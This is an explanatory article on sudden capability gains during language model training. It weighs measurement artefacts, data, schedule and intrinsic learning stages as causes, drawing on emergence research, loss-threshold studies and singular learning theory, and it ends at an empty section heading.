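# Sudden capability gains during AI training: built-in stages or effects of data and schedule

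## How capabilities change during training, and what could make them jump

Sudden capability gains are abrupt improvements in what a neural network can do after a long stretch of training with little visible progress. Researchers have recorded them in language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, and in far smaller networks that learn arithmetic or logic puzzles. They disagree about the cause. Some think the gains reflect stages inherent in how networks learn. Others attribute them to the training data, to changes that developers make during training, or to tests that make gradual progress look sudden. Psychologists had much the same argument about whether children develop in stages.

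Copying is a clear case of a sudden gain. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measures the advantage that five versions of Pythia, a public family of language models, have in predicting random sequences that repeat. After 1.07 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or a piece of one), the advantage was 0.022 nats, or practically nothing. One stage later it was 9.7 nats, equivalent to making the correct token about 16,000 times as likely.

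A *sharp transition* is a large gain on a stated measure over a period that is short compared with the training before it. A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which a stated measure hardly changes. Both depend on the measure, so a model's score on one test can plateau while its score on another climbs.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network passes data through layers of connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes, and that useful patterns form through these adjustments.

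A language model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth costs 4.6. *Gradient descent* reduces this loss. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, and the algorithm moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction. One such move is a *step*:

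θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · (1/N) · Σₖ ∇ℓ(xₖ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights before step t, x₁ to x_N are the examples in that step's batch, ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The *learning rate* ηₜ sets how far the weights move. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this batch average to describe training in general. Large runs usually replace this formula with a method such as Adam, which also uses the gradients from earlier batches.

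In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each. Each run took 143,000 steps, and each step used 1,024 sequences, or about two million tokens. The learning rate rose during a short warm-up and then fell along a cosine curve. For each run they changed the *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, which here were the initial weights and the shuffling of the documents. They also saved 154 *checkpoints*, or copies of the model, during each run. They saved one at the start, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000.

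This spacing limits how sharp a transition anyone can observe. The figure of 1.07 billion tokens in the copying example corresponds to step 512, and the next public checkpoint is at step 1,000. Almost as much training lies between the two as before the first, so the two scores are not enough to tell whether the ability took twenty steps to form or four hundred. Later checkpoints are much closer together relative to the training already done. The interval between steps 50,000 and 51,000, for example, equals 2 per cent of the training before it.

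### From pretraining to post-training

Most of a language model's training is *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next token in a huge, usually shuffled body of text. The *data mixture* is the proportion of each kind of text in that body. A *curriculum* is a deliberate order of presentation. Many curricula run from easy to hard, but Xu and colleagues point out that the term implies control over timing, not a particular direction.

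Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a complete modern training run in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to help them handle long documents. For the model with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days, and the post-training that followed took about nine.

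The second of these phases is *mid-training*. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. It commonly refers to a late, shorter part of pretraining that uses selected data, usually with a falling learning rate. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe phases that refine the data, adapt the learning rate and lengthen the text a model can take in. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) emphasizes combining high-quality data with a fast fall in the learning rate. Because two or three of these changes happen together, it is harder to tell which one caused a jump.

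Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. Developers first train it on example answers and often on pairs of better and worse ones. In *reinforcement learning* the model then produces its own answers, and an automatic check or a learned score rewards the good ones. The objective is no longer to predict existing text, and the training examples now depend on what the model can already do. This dependence creates a feedback loop that ordinary pretraining lacks.

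All the planned changes in learning rate, data source and objective make up the *training schedule*.

### Jumps over time and jumps across sizes

Much of the earlier debate concerned "emergent abilities", which finished large models have and finished small ones lack. A jump during one model's training is a different observation, though the two are connected. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, with ten seeds each, and looked for the first checkpoint at which a model's most probable next token in a repetition task was correct. Only some seeds of the smaller models reached that point, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models reached it earlier on average.

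The checkpoints show that the ability appears at a particular time in each run, and that greater size makes it more likely to appear early. If we compared only the finished models, the ability would seem to come with size. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likewise thinks that the dispute over emergence becomes clearer when researchers focus on the training process instead of model size.

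### Four possible sources of a jump

A sudden capability gain could come from any part of the update formula: the weights, the rule that moves them, the examples in the batch, or the learning rate and loss, which developers can change on a planned date. The test used to measure the capability is another possible cause because it is not part of the formula, so its score could jump without a sudden change in the model.

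Scores on a test that gives credit only for completely correct answers can stay at zero while the model improves, then rise quickly when the last errors disappear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside the model during single training runs. In the repetition task, for example, the probability of the correct token jumped along with accuracy. Probability has no pass threshold, although changes near zero still look flat when it is plotted.

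A second possibility is that the learning process itself could produce long waits and quick gains, even with steady training on unchanging data. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, often learn a partial solution during the plateau before a jump. In multi-digit addition, a model may predict the final carry correctly while it still fails on harder digits. Baherwani and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens against one another. When they copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it, most of the later performance appeared at once. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the bottleneck, though it does not explain why they formed when they did.

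The training data could explain a sudden gain. A skill may need a certain amount or proportion of relevant text, or that text may happen to arrive late in training. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which mixing data sources induced sharp transitions that depended on the mixing ratio and model size.

Finally, the training schedule can cause a jump. Developers choose when to cut the learning rate steeply, switch to mathematical text or start reinforcement learning. Each of these alters the training conditions, so a jump that coincides with one need not reflect a built-in stage in the model. Switching text is also a change in data, so the schedule and data categories overlap. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change the text and the learning rate independently.

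### Twin runs and the meaning of "intrinsic"

If training has built-in stages, models go through an *intrinsic progression*, a sequence of changes that persists when the data order and training schedule change but the overall data distribution does not. One way to test this would be to train the same kind of network twice on the same texts in the same overall proportions, changing only the order of the texts or the learning-rate curve. If the sequence differs between the two runs, it is not intrinsic.

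The twins may learn skills at different times, but they must learn them in the same order. To compare the order, researchers need a date for each skill. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, use the *emergence time*, the first checkpoint at which a model passes a stated score on a task.

What is intrinsic in this sense can still depend on the data. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that language models acquire words in an order that depends mainly on how often the words occur in the corpus. Twin models trained on the same corpus share those frequencies, so they could agree perfectly because of the text, and only changing the data mixture can reveal this.

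A version of the experiment that needs less compute starts both twin runs from the same checkpoint and trains them separately from there. If that checkpoint comes late in training, the runs may agree because their shared training had already determined the outcome. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which runs that separated early could reach quite different solutions, while runs that separated later tended to reach closely connected ones.

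The closest existing comparisons between near-identical training runs use small models. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) analysed Pythia models with 160 million weights, including three runs that varied only the data order and three that varied only the initial weights. They scored each training example by how much its update reduced the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. Literary text stood out early in training, and scientific and technical text stood out later. This pattern was highly consistent across the runs that varied only the initial weights, and somewhat less so across those that varied only the data order.

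That result favours an intrinsic progression, but it is a weak test because two random shuffles give a model nearly the same mix of text at every point in the run. A corpus sorted by subject or difficulty would be a stronger test. The learning-rate schedule also did not vary, and the test measured movement towards the final weights, which is not a capability.

Evidence from test scores is mixed. Van der Wal and colleagues found the same broad phases across their seeds, the first from about step 1,000 to 10,000 and the second from there to 100,000, with two unstable runs as outliers. Baherwani and colleagues found that the repetition skill arrived at widely different times from seed to seed. These findings are compatible because each phase spans a tenfold range of steps, so a single skill can arrive early or late within it. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to the initial weights.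 However, their model sizes and ten seeds match the *PolyPythias* runs, in which the data order also varied between seeds, so data order may account for part of the variation.

### Interventions that separate the explanations

Each explanation, taken alone, makes different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| What the experimenter changes | If the measure causes the jump | If the learning process causes it | If the data cause it | If the schedule causes it |
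|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measure: score the same checkpoints on a continuous scale | The jump becomes a gradual rise | The jump remains | The jump remains | The jump remains |
| The seed, for initial weights only | The underlying rise stays gradual; its crossing of the pass mark may shift | The jump recurs, perhaps at another time; an intrinsic sequence stays the same | The jump recurs after about the same exposure to the relevant text | The jump recurs at the planned change |
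| The data order, with the same texts overall | The underlying rise stays gradual | The sequence of gains survives, though dates may shift | If order matters, the jump follows the relevant texts; if only overall proportions matter, it still occurs | The jump stays at the planned change |
| The data mixture | The underlying rise stays gradual, at a different speed | A jump still occurs if the task remains learnable | The jump moves, disappears or appears at some proportion | The jump stays at the planned change |
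| The schedule, for example a later cut in the learning rate | The underlying rise stays gradual | The sequence survives; dates may shift | A change of learning rate alone has little effect; a later switch of data source delays the jump | The jump moves with the change, or disappears without it |

No single row is enough to identify the cause of a jump. Suppose a mathematics score jumps at the start of mid-training, and the jump still appears on a continuous measure. The cause could be the new text, the falling learning rate, or both. Two more runs would help, one with the new text at the old learning rate and one with the old text at the falling rate. If neither run shows the jump, it may have required both changes.

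These causes probably often act together. Barez and colleagues cite work in which sparse attention, where a model concentrates on a few relevant tokens, emerged abruptly and depended on repetition in the training data. In that case, the learning process explains why the change was abrupt, and the data help determine whether and when it happens. An all-or-nothing test could also make the change look more abrupt than it was.

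Cost is the main obstacle to such experiments. Barez and colleagues regard controlled manipulation of the training data as the strongest kind of evidence, but note that researchers seldom attempt it at realistic scale. In one exception they describe, researchers trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each to test the removal of dangerous biological knowledge. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small networks or from checkpoints of already completed training runs.

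### Why it matters for safety tests

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before training ends. Barez and colleagues warn that if an ability can appear between two evaluations, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer "limited assurance about the final model". Training loss is a poor warning sign because it is an average over all tokens, which can fall smoothly while an individual skill improves suddenly.

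The right precaution depends on what caused the jump. If the cause is the measure, a finer score on the same checkpoints would have shown the ability developing beforehand. If jumps follow the training schedule, evaluators can look for them soon after each planned change. If the timing varies with the random seed, not finding an ability in one run is weak evidence about a second run of the same recipe, and evaluators would have to test the second model at its own checkpoints.

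## When a jump comes from the way performance is measured

Before explaining a jump, researchers have to establish how sudden it was. The axis of a plot, the spacing of the checkpoints and the scoring rule can each make a gradual gain look abrupt.

### A number for suddenness

Suppose a score starts at one level and settles at a higher one. Its *sharpness* is the number of steps between 10 and 90 per cent of the gain, divided by the number of steps from the start of training to the midpoint of the gain:

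sharpness = (t₉₀ − t₁₀) / t₅₀

A low sharpness value means a sudden change. A score that makes 10 per cent of its gain by step 900, half by step 1,000 and 90 per cent by step 1,100 has a sharpness of 0.2, while one that climbs at a constant rate from the first step to the last has a sharpness of 1.6. Dividing by the midpoint step matters because 200 steps is a long time at step 300 and a very short one at step 100,000. The value also depends on the final level, so a run that stops while the score is still rising will give a misleading midpoint.

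Many plots of training use a logarithmic time axis, on which every tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. If the score that climbs at a constant rate is plotted this way from step 1 to step 100,000, the first 10,000 steps fill four fifths of the width but contain only a tenth of the gain. The curve looks flat for most of the plot and then shoots up. A linear axis instead makes early changes look abrupt. In a run of 143,000 steps, a gain that begins around step 500, reaches its midpoint at step 1,000 and is nearly complete at step 2,000 fills about 1 per cent of the plot and looks like a vertical line. Sharpness does not depend on the axis, and this gain has a sharpness of 1.5, which is almost as gradual as the constant climb.

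The gap between two checkpoints sets an upper limit on the sharpness value. With the midpoint placed halfway between the checkpoints, that limit is about 0.65 for a skill that a Pythia model gains between steps 512 and 1,000, and 0.02 for one it gains between steps 50,000 and 51,000.

Scoring a skill as pass or fail hides the shape of its learning curve. Baherwani and colleagues date the repetition skill to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it. Under their rule, a model can pass by raising the correct token's probability from 0.30 to 0.32 if the most likely wrong token has a probability of 0.31. Only the underlying probability, which they also plotted, can show whether the model improved suddenly.

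### Emergence as Wei and colleagues described it

The dispute over measurement began with the emergent abilities of finished large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and collected dozens of cases. On one arithmetic test, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

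Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, warning that a test that accepts only exact answers can make small improvements look like emergence. In six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

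"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" did not treat the size at which an ability appeared as fixed. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion weights, scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not. The paper suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

### The mirage argument

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the point about scoring into a general argument. It has four premises:

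1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they use L(N) = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. The probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−L), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests award a point only if the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model gets an answer of K tokens completely right with probability p^K.
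4. Tests are finite. With n questions the smallest score above zero is 1/n, so a weak model may appear to have no ability at all.

Given these premises, steady improvement can produce a long plateau and then a steep rise. The same algebra applies to the checkpoints of a single run, with N as the number of training steps instead of the number of weights, provided that the loss on the task falls smoothly.

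Take answers of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Share of answers fully correct | Expected correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 82 |

If answers are ten tokens long and errors are independent, a model whose accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80 makes three fewer errors per answer on average, and its exact-match score rises by about 0.11. When accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the average number of errors falls by less than one, but the score rises by 0.47. On a test of 100 questions, a model with an accuracy per token of 0.50 has a 91 per cent chance of getting no answer completely right.

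Exact-match scoring has a large effect on sharpness. If accuracy per token climbs at a constant rate from 0 to 1, its sharpness is 1.6. The exact-match score on ten tokens reaches 0.1 when accuracy per token is 0.794, 0.5 when it is 0.933 and 0.9 when it is 0.990, so the sharpness of that score is about 0.21. With answers of 100 tokens, it would be about 0.02 for the same model and training.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

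Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped when the answers had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

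They also generated many more questions while keeping the exact-match rule. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^K predicts. This is strong evidence because it shows hidden progress without changing the measure. However, they tested only four model sizes, and a smooth line through four points could miss a jump between two of them.

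Schaeffer and colleagues found signs of emergence in BIG-Bench under at most 5 of 39 measures. Two measures, exact string match and a multiple-choice score of 1 or 0, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases that Wei had annotated as emergent. That percentage would be more informative with a count of how many tasks used those two measures. They also point out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, measure and model family that a few apparent jumps could arise by chance.

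Researchers have also produced jumps deliberately by changing how they measure performance. Among small networks that compress and rebuild photographs, larger ones made steadily smaller errors. When the researchers instead counted how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly as size increased.

In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer put the conclusion strongly: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." He and his co-authors are more cautious in the paper, where they call some earlier claims mirages but state that they do not mean language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

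### Do the premises hold?

The premise most open to doubt is that loss falls smoothly. Researchers established this for the average over a large body of text, but the argument needs it to be true of the few tokens that decide a particular task. It may not always be, since the probability of the single-token answer in the repetition task jumped.

Measuring performance by probability also distorts the shape of progress, because probability is a curved function of loss. If the loss on a token falls at a constant rate from 10 nats to 0, the probability stays below 0.1 for 77 per cent of that time and then rises with a sharpness of about 0.24. To test whether this could explain a jump like the one in the repetition task, suppose the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within 1,000 steps, so that the loss falls by 2.2 nats. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats,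 which at that rate would fall almost to zero in about 5,000 steps. The change takes longer when measured by loss, but it would still be sharp if it came after 50,000 steps of training.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, recorded per-token accuracy alongside exact match to guard against scoring effects. They trained transformers on an invented language with its own grammar and rules about which words can go together. Several measures showed sudden learning at the same time. The researchers propose calling a capability emergent only if several tasks improve abruptly together and the model is learning a regularity behind those tasks at that point. Requiring several tasks helps rule out a scoring artefact. Exact match delays the apparent gain more for long answers than for short ones, so it would not normally make tasks with different answer lengths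 jump together.

Errors are plainly not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. When adding numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are completely right than p^K predicts. With an accuracy of 0.80 at each of ten positions, the share of perfect answers could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80, depending on how the errors overlap. Clustering therefore tends to make exact match rise less sharply than in the worked example, so the formula is a rough guide.

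Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, since the answer may be a single letter and p to the power of one is just p. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit until the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other. This explains a jump on a single question, but the average over thousands of questions will jump only if the model starts getting many of them right at about the same time, and the scoring rule does not explain why it would. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures error in the probabilities, but Du and colleagues later disputed what that showed.

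Measurement can also hide a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two-peaked distributions across seeds among the discontinuities that remain when the measure is changed. In a two-peaked distribution, some runs of the same recipe have the skill, others lack it, and few fall in between. If each run acquires the skill suddenly but at a different time, the average over runs will rise gradually. Psychologists face the same problem with the vocabulary spurt in children, which can be flattened by averaging over many of them.

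### The measure that matters to a user

Edit distance gives partial credit for an answer with nine of ten digits correct. This helps researchers study learning, but the answer is of little use to someone who has to pay a bill for that amount. Similarly, a program that fails to run because of one wrong symbol may be worth no more to its user than one with twenty mistakes. In such cases, the all-or-nothing score describes the model's usefulness better than the smooth one.

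If a task has ten stages that must all succeed, and the success rate at each stage rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the model goes from completing about a third of its attempts to about four fifths. The change in what people can do with the model is large even though the learning was gradual. The same would be true of a dangerous task with many stages, so a safety evaluator cannot dismiss a jump just because it disappears when performance is scored more finely.

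Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and knew of no study on whether people's judgments of model outputs have a threshold. A developer can avoid much of the conflict between smooth and strict scores by recording both, using the smooth score to follow learning and the strict one to decide whether the model is good enough.

### Thresholds that smoother measures did not remove

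Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged the mirage argument most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or training time.

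On each of twelve tests, the points for the three model sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one at the same loss. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, the models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

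They then scored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways, by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here yᵢⱼ is the true label for option j of question i, ŷᵢⱼ is the model's probability and n is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. The threshold near 2.2 remained under both measures.

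The Brier score had been falling before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not be hidden progress. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model's predictions depend on the question. On such a test, a fall towards 0.75 may show only that the model has become less overconfident. The score has to drop below 0.75 to show that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

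They apply the same reasoning to the four BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models did not mean they were getting better at answering. This explanation of the scores is a hypothesis, but it shows that a continuous measure can mislead too. The probability of the correct option's text can mislead in a similar way, because the probabilities of the wrong options may rise at the same time.

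Du and colleagues have good evidence that the delay on MMLU and C-Eval is not just a product of 0-or-1 scoring. Their evidence is weaker for the word problems, which they scored by exact match and did not rescore with a continuous measure. The multiple-choice format is also an unlikely cause of the delay on MMLU and C-Eval, since a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four delayed tests improve later because they are harder.

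A threshold does not imply a sharp transition, because scores on the four tests began to improve at a definite loss but then rose gradually. The plots show scores against loss rather than training steps, so they do not show how many steps the rise took. Loss usually falls more slowly as training goes on, and the same improvement in loss therefore takes more steps late in a run than early. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply to every model, because loss depends on the corpus and on how the developers split text into tokens. The amount of test-like text in the corpus may also move the threshold.

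### Can anyone predict test scores from loss?

If loss determined test scores, developers could foresee many jumps. Later work supports this link only for models trained on the same pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which such models had equal capabilities at equal loss, even when they differed in size and architecture. Even then, developers cannot use this finding to predict how a model will score at a loss that no earlier model has reached.

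*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable trend on 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28 (61 per cent), scores rose and then fell, got worse as loss fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. Because sudden gains were only one of these patterns, the 61 per cent is not an estimate of how common jumps are.

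The researchers also found that ordinary choices, such as which text they used to compute loss and which models they compared, could change the trend. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one training corpus looked better than another when they computed loss on web text, but worse when they computed it on program code. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one group of models because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend appeared in a group with a wider range.

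Performance is hard to forecast partly because of multiple-choice scoring. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model's choice depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, so a forecast has to predict both. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still fail if its confidence in one wrong answer grows faster.

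Training data add to the problem because, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes, models trained with the same compute on different text can differ in their test scores. Many earlier forecasting studies did not address this.

The usual forecasting method assumes that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises such curves as too rigid. It proposes a neural network that predicts scores from the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, which keep detail that averaging removes.

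How suddenly a capability improves is separate from how predictable the improvement is. An S-shaped curve can take half a training run to rise and still surprise a forecaster who has seen only its flat beginning. A sudden jump would be easy to predict if it always happened at the same loss.

### Jumps that survive a finer measure

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a test score can jump even when the model learns smoothly, and that this probably happened in some well-known cases. This does not mean that every jump arises this way, and they themselves suggest that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to. Lourie, Cho and colleagues likewise conclude from later studies that well-chosen measures reduce irregular behaviour but do not eliminate it.

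Stretching one part of a scale can make almost any continuous rise look steeper or gentler, so no scale is entirely neutral. Researchers can check for this by scoring the same checkpoints on the loss on the correct answer as well as the original test, adding enough questions to detect weak performance, and comparing how sharp the change is under each measure. If the change is gradual on the loss scale, there may be no sudden event in training to explain.

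When the change stays sharp under a finer score, the mirage argument cannot help explain it further. The formation of an attention circuit, the arrival of relevant text or a cut in the learning rate could each produce the same curve, and an even finer score would not show which one did.

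## Methods for finding transitions inside a training run

A test score can reveal a jump only in the ability it tests. To find changes that nobody specified in advance, researchers also examine the shape of the loss around a checkpoint, the weights, the loss on individual examples and the spread of results across random seeds. The methods define a transition differently, so a claim that a run has five stages means little without knowing how the stages were counted.

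### Complexity as a volume

The *local learning coefficient* measures a network's effective complexity by how fast the loss rises around its current weights. For example, if a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below a small number ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the w² region a hundredfold but the w⁴ region only tenfold.

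In a network with many weights, the low-loss region has a volume V(ε). For small ε it follows

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is another property of the region's shape, equal to 1 in the examples above. The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. If weights affect the loss independently, their contributions add, so 100 weights that each act like w² give a coefficient of 50. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A low coefficient therefore means many nearby settings work about equally well, and the network effectively uses fewer weights than it has. Steepness alone doesn't change the coefficient, so a loss of 10w² also gives 1/2, because the factor of 10 narrows the region by the same proportion at every ε.

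Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimator that Lau and colleagues developed:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*))

The checkpoint's weights are w*, and ℓₙ is the average loss on n examples. E is an average over nearby weights w. A sampling program finds these by taking small gradient steps, each with added random noise and a pull back towards w*. β controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. If the pull is weak, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for the w² example and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the same values as the volume calculation.

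The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that also gives a reason to expect jumps. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as examples arrive. Its belief concentrates in the region with the lowest *free energy*, approximately

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where n is the number of examples seen and L is the region's loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a coefficient 100 higher. The simple solution wins until n reaches about 117,000, when the advantage in loss outweighs the cost of complexity. If the smaller terms of the formula are ignored, the odds are about 40,000 to 1 for the simple solution when n is 1 per cent below this point, and about 40,000 to 1 against it when n is 1 per cent above. The data have not changed in kind, yet the preferred solution switches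 almost at once.

Gradient descent updates a single set of weights rather than a probability distribution over possible weights. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treat the theory as an analogy for choosing what to measure, and say its general connection to ordinary training is not yet understood.

### Five stages in a small language model

They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, and estimated the coefficient throughout training. The estimates took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. They smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They then looked for changes in the model that might correspond to the stages.

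| Stage | Training steps | Changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens; begins to use each token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads; predicts better late in a text than early in it |
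| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

An attention head is one of the parallel units that carry out attention. In LM3 and LM4 the heads combine into an *induction circuit*, which copies repeated sequences. The tokenizer in this experiment splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again later in the text, the circuit locates the earlier "D" and predicts the token that followed it, "urs".

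The boundary between LM1 and LM2 has the best support, including two measurements that don't use the coefficient. Near the boundary, the model's predictions came closest to those based only on the frequencies of token pairs, with a score just 0.3 nats above the best possible. Erasing the model's positional information had a negligible effect on its loss before the boundary but increased it afterwards.

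Not all of these stages are sharp transitions. LM3 begins after 6,500 steps of training and lasts 2,000 steps, and LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. The method detects a pause between periods of change, and the change itself may be slow.

The same four stages appeared in all five seeds, which varied the initial weights and the batch schedule, though LM5 split into further stages in three of them. The number of stages found also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for calling a slope flat and the use of a logarithmic time axis. Once these are fixed, a program can place the boundaries without further judgement.

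A deeper problem with the estimates is that the theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum, where no small change in the weights lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one, so the sampling program may drift towards better weights and measure the wrong region. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by using a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, but they have no theoretical explanation for why this works.

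The researchers also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They found four stage boundaries in that run using the coefficient, but only one of them using simpler measures of the loss surface's curvature.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

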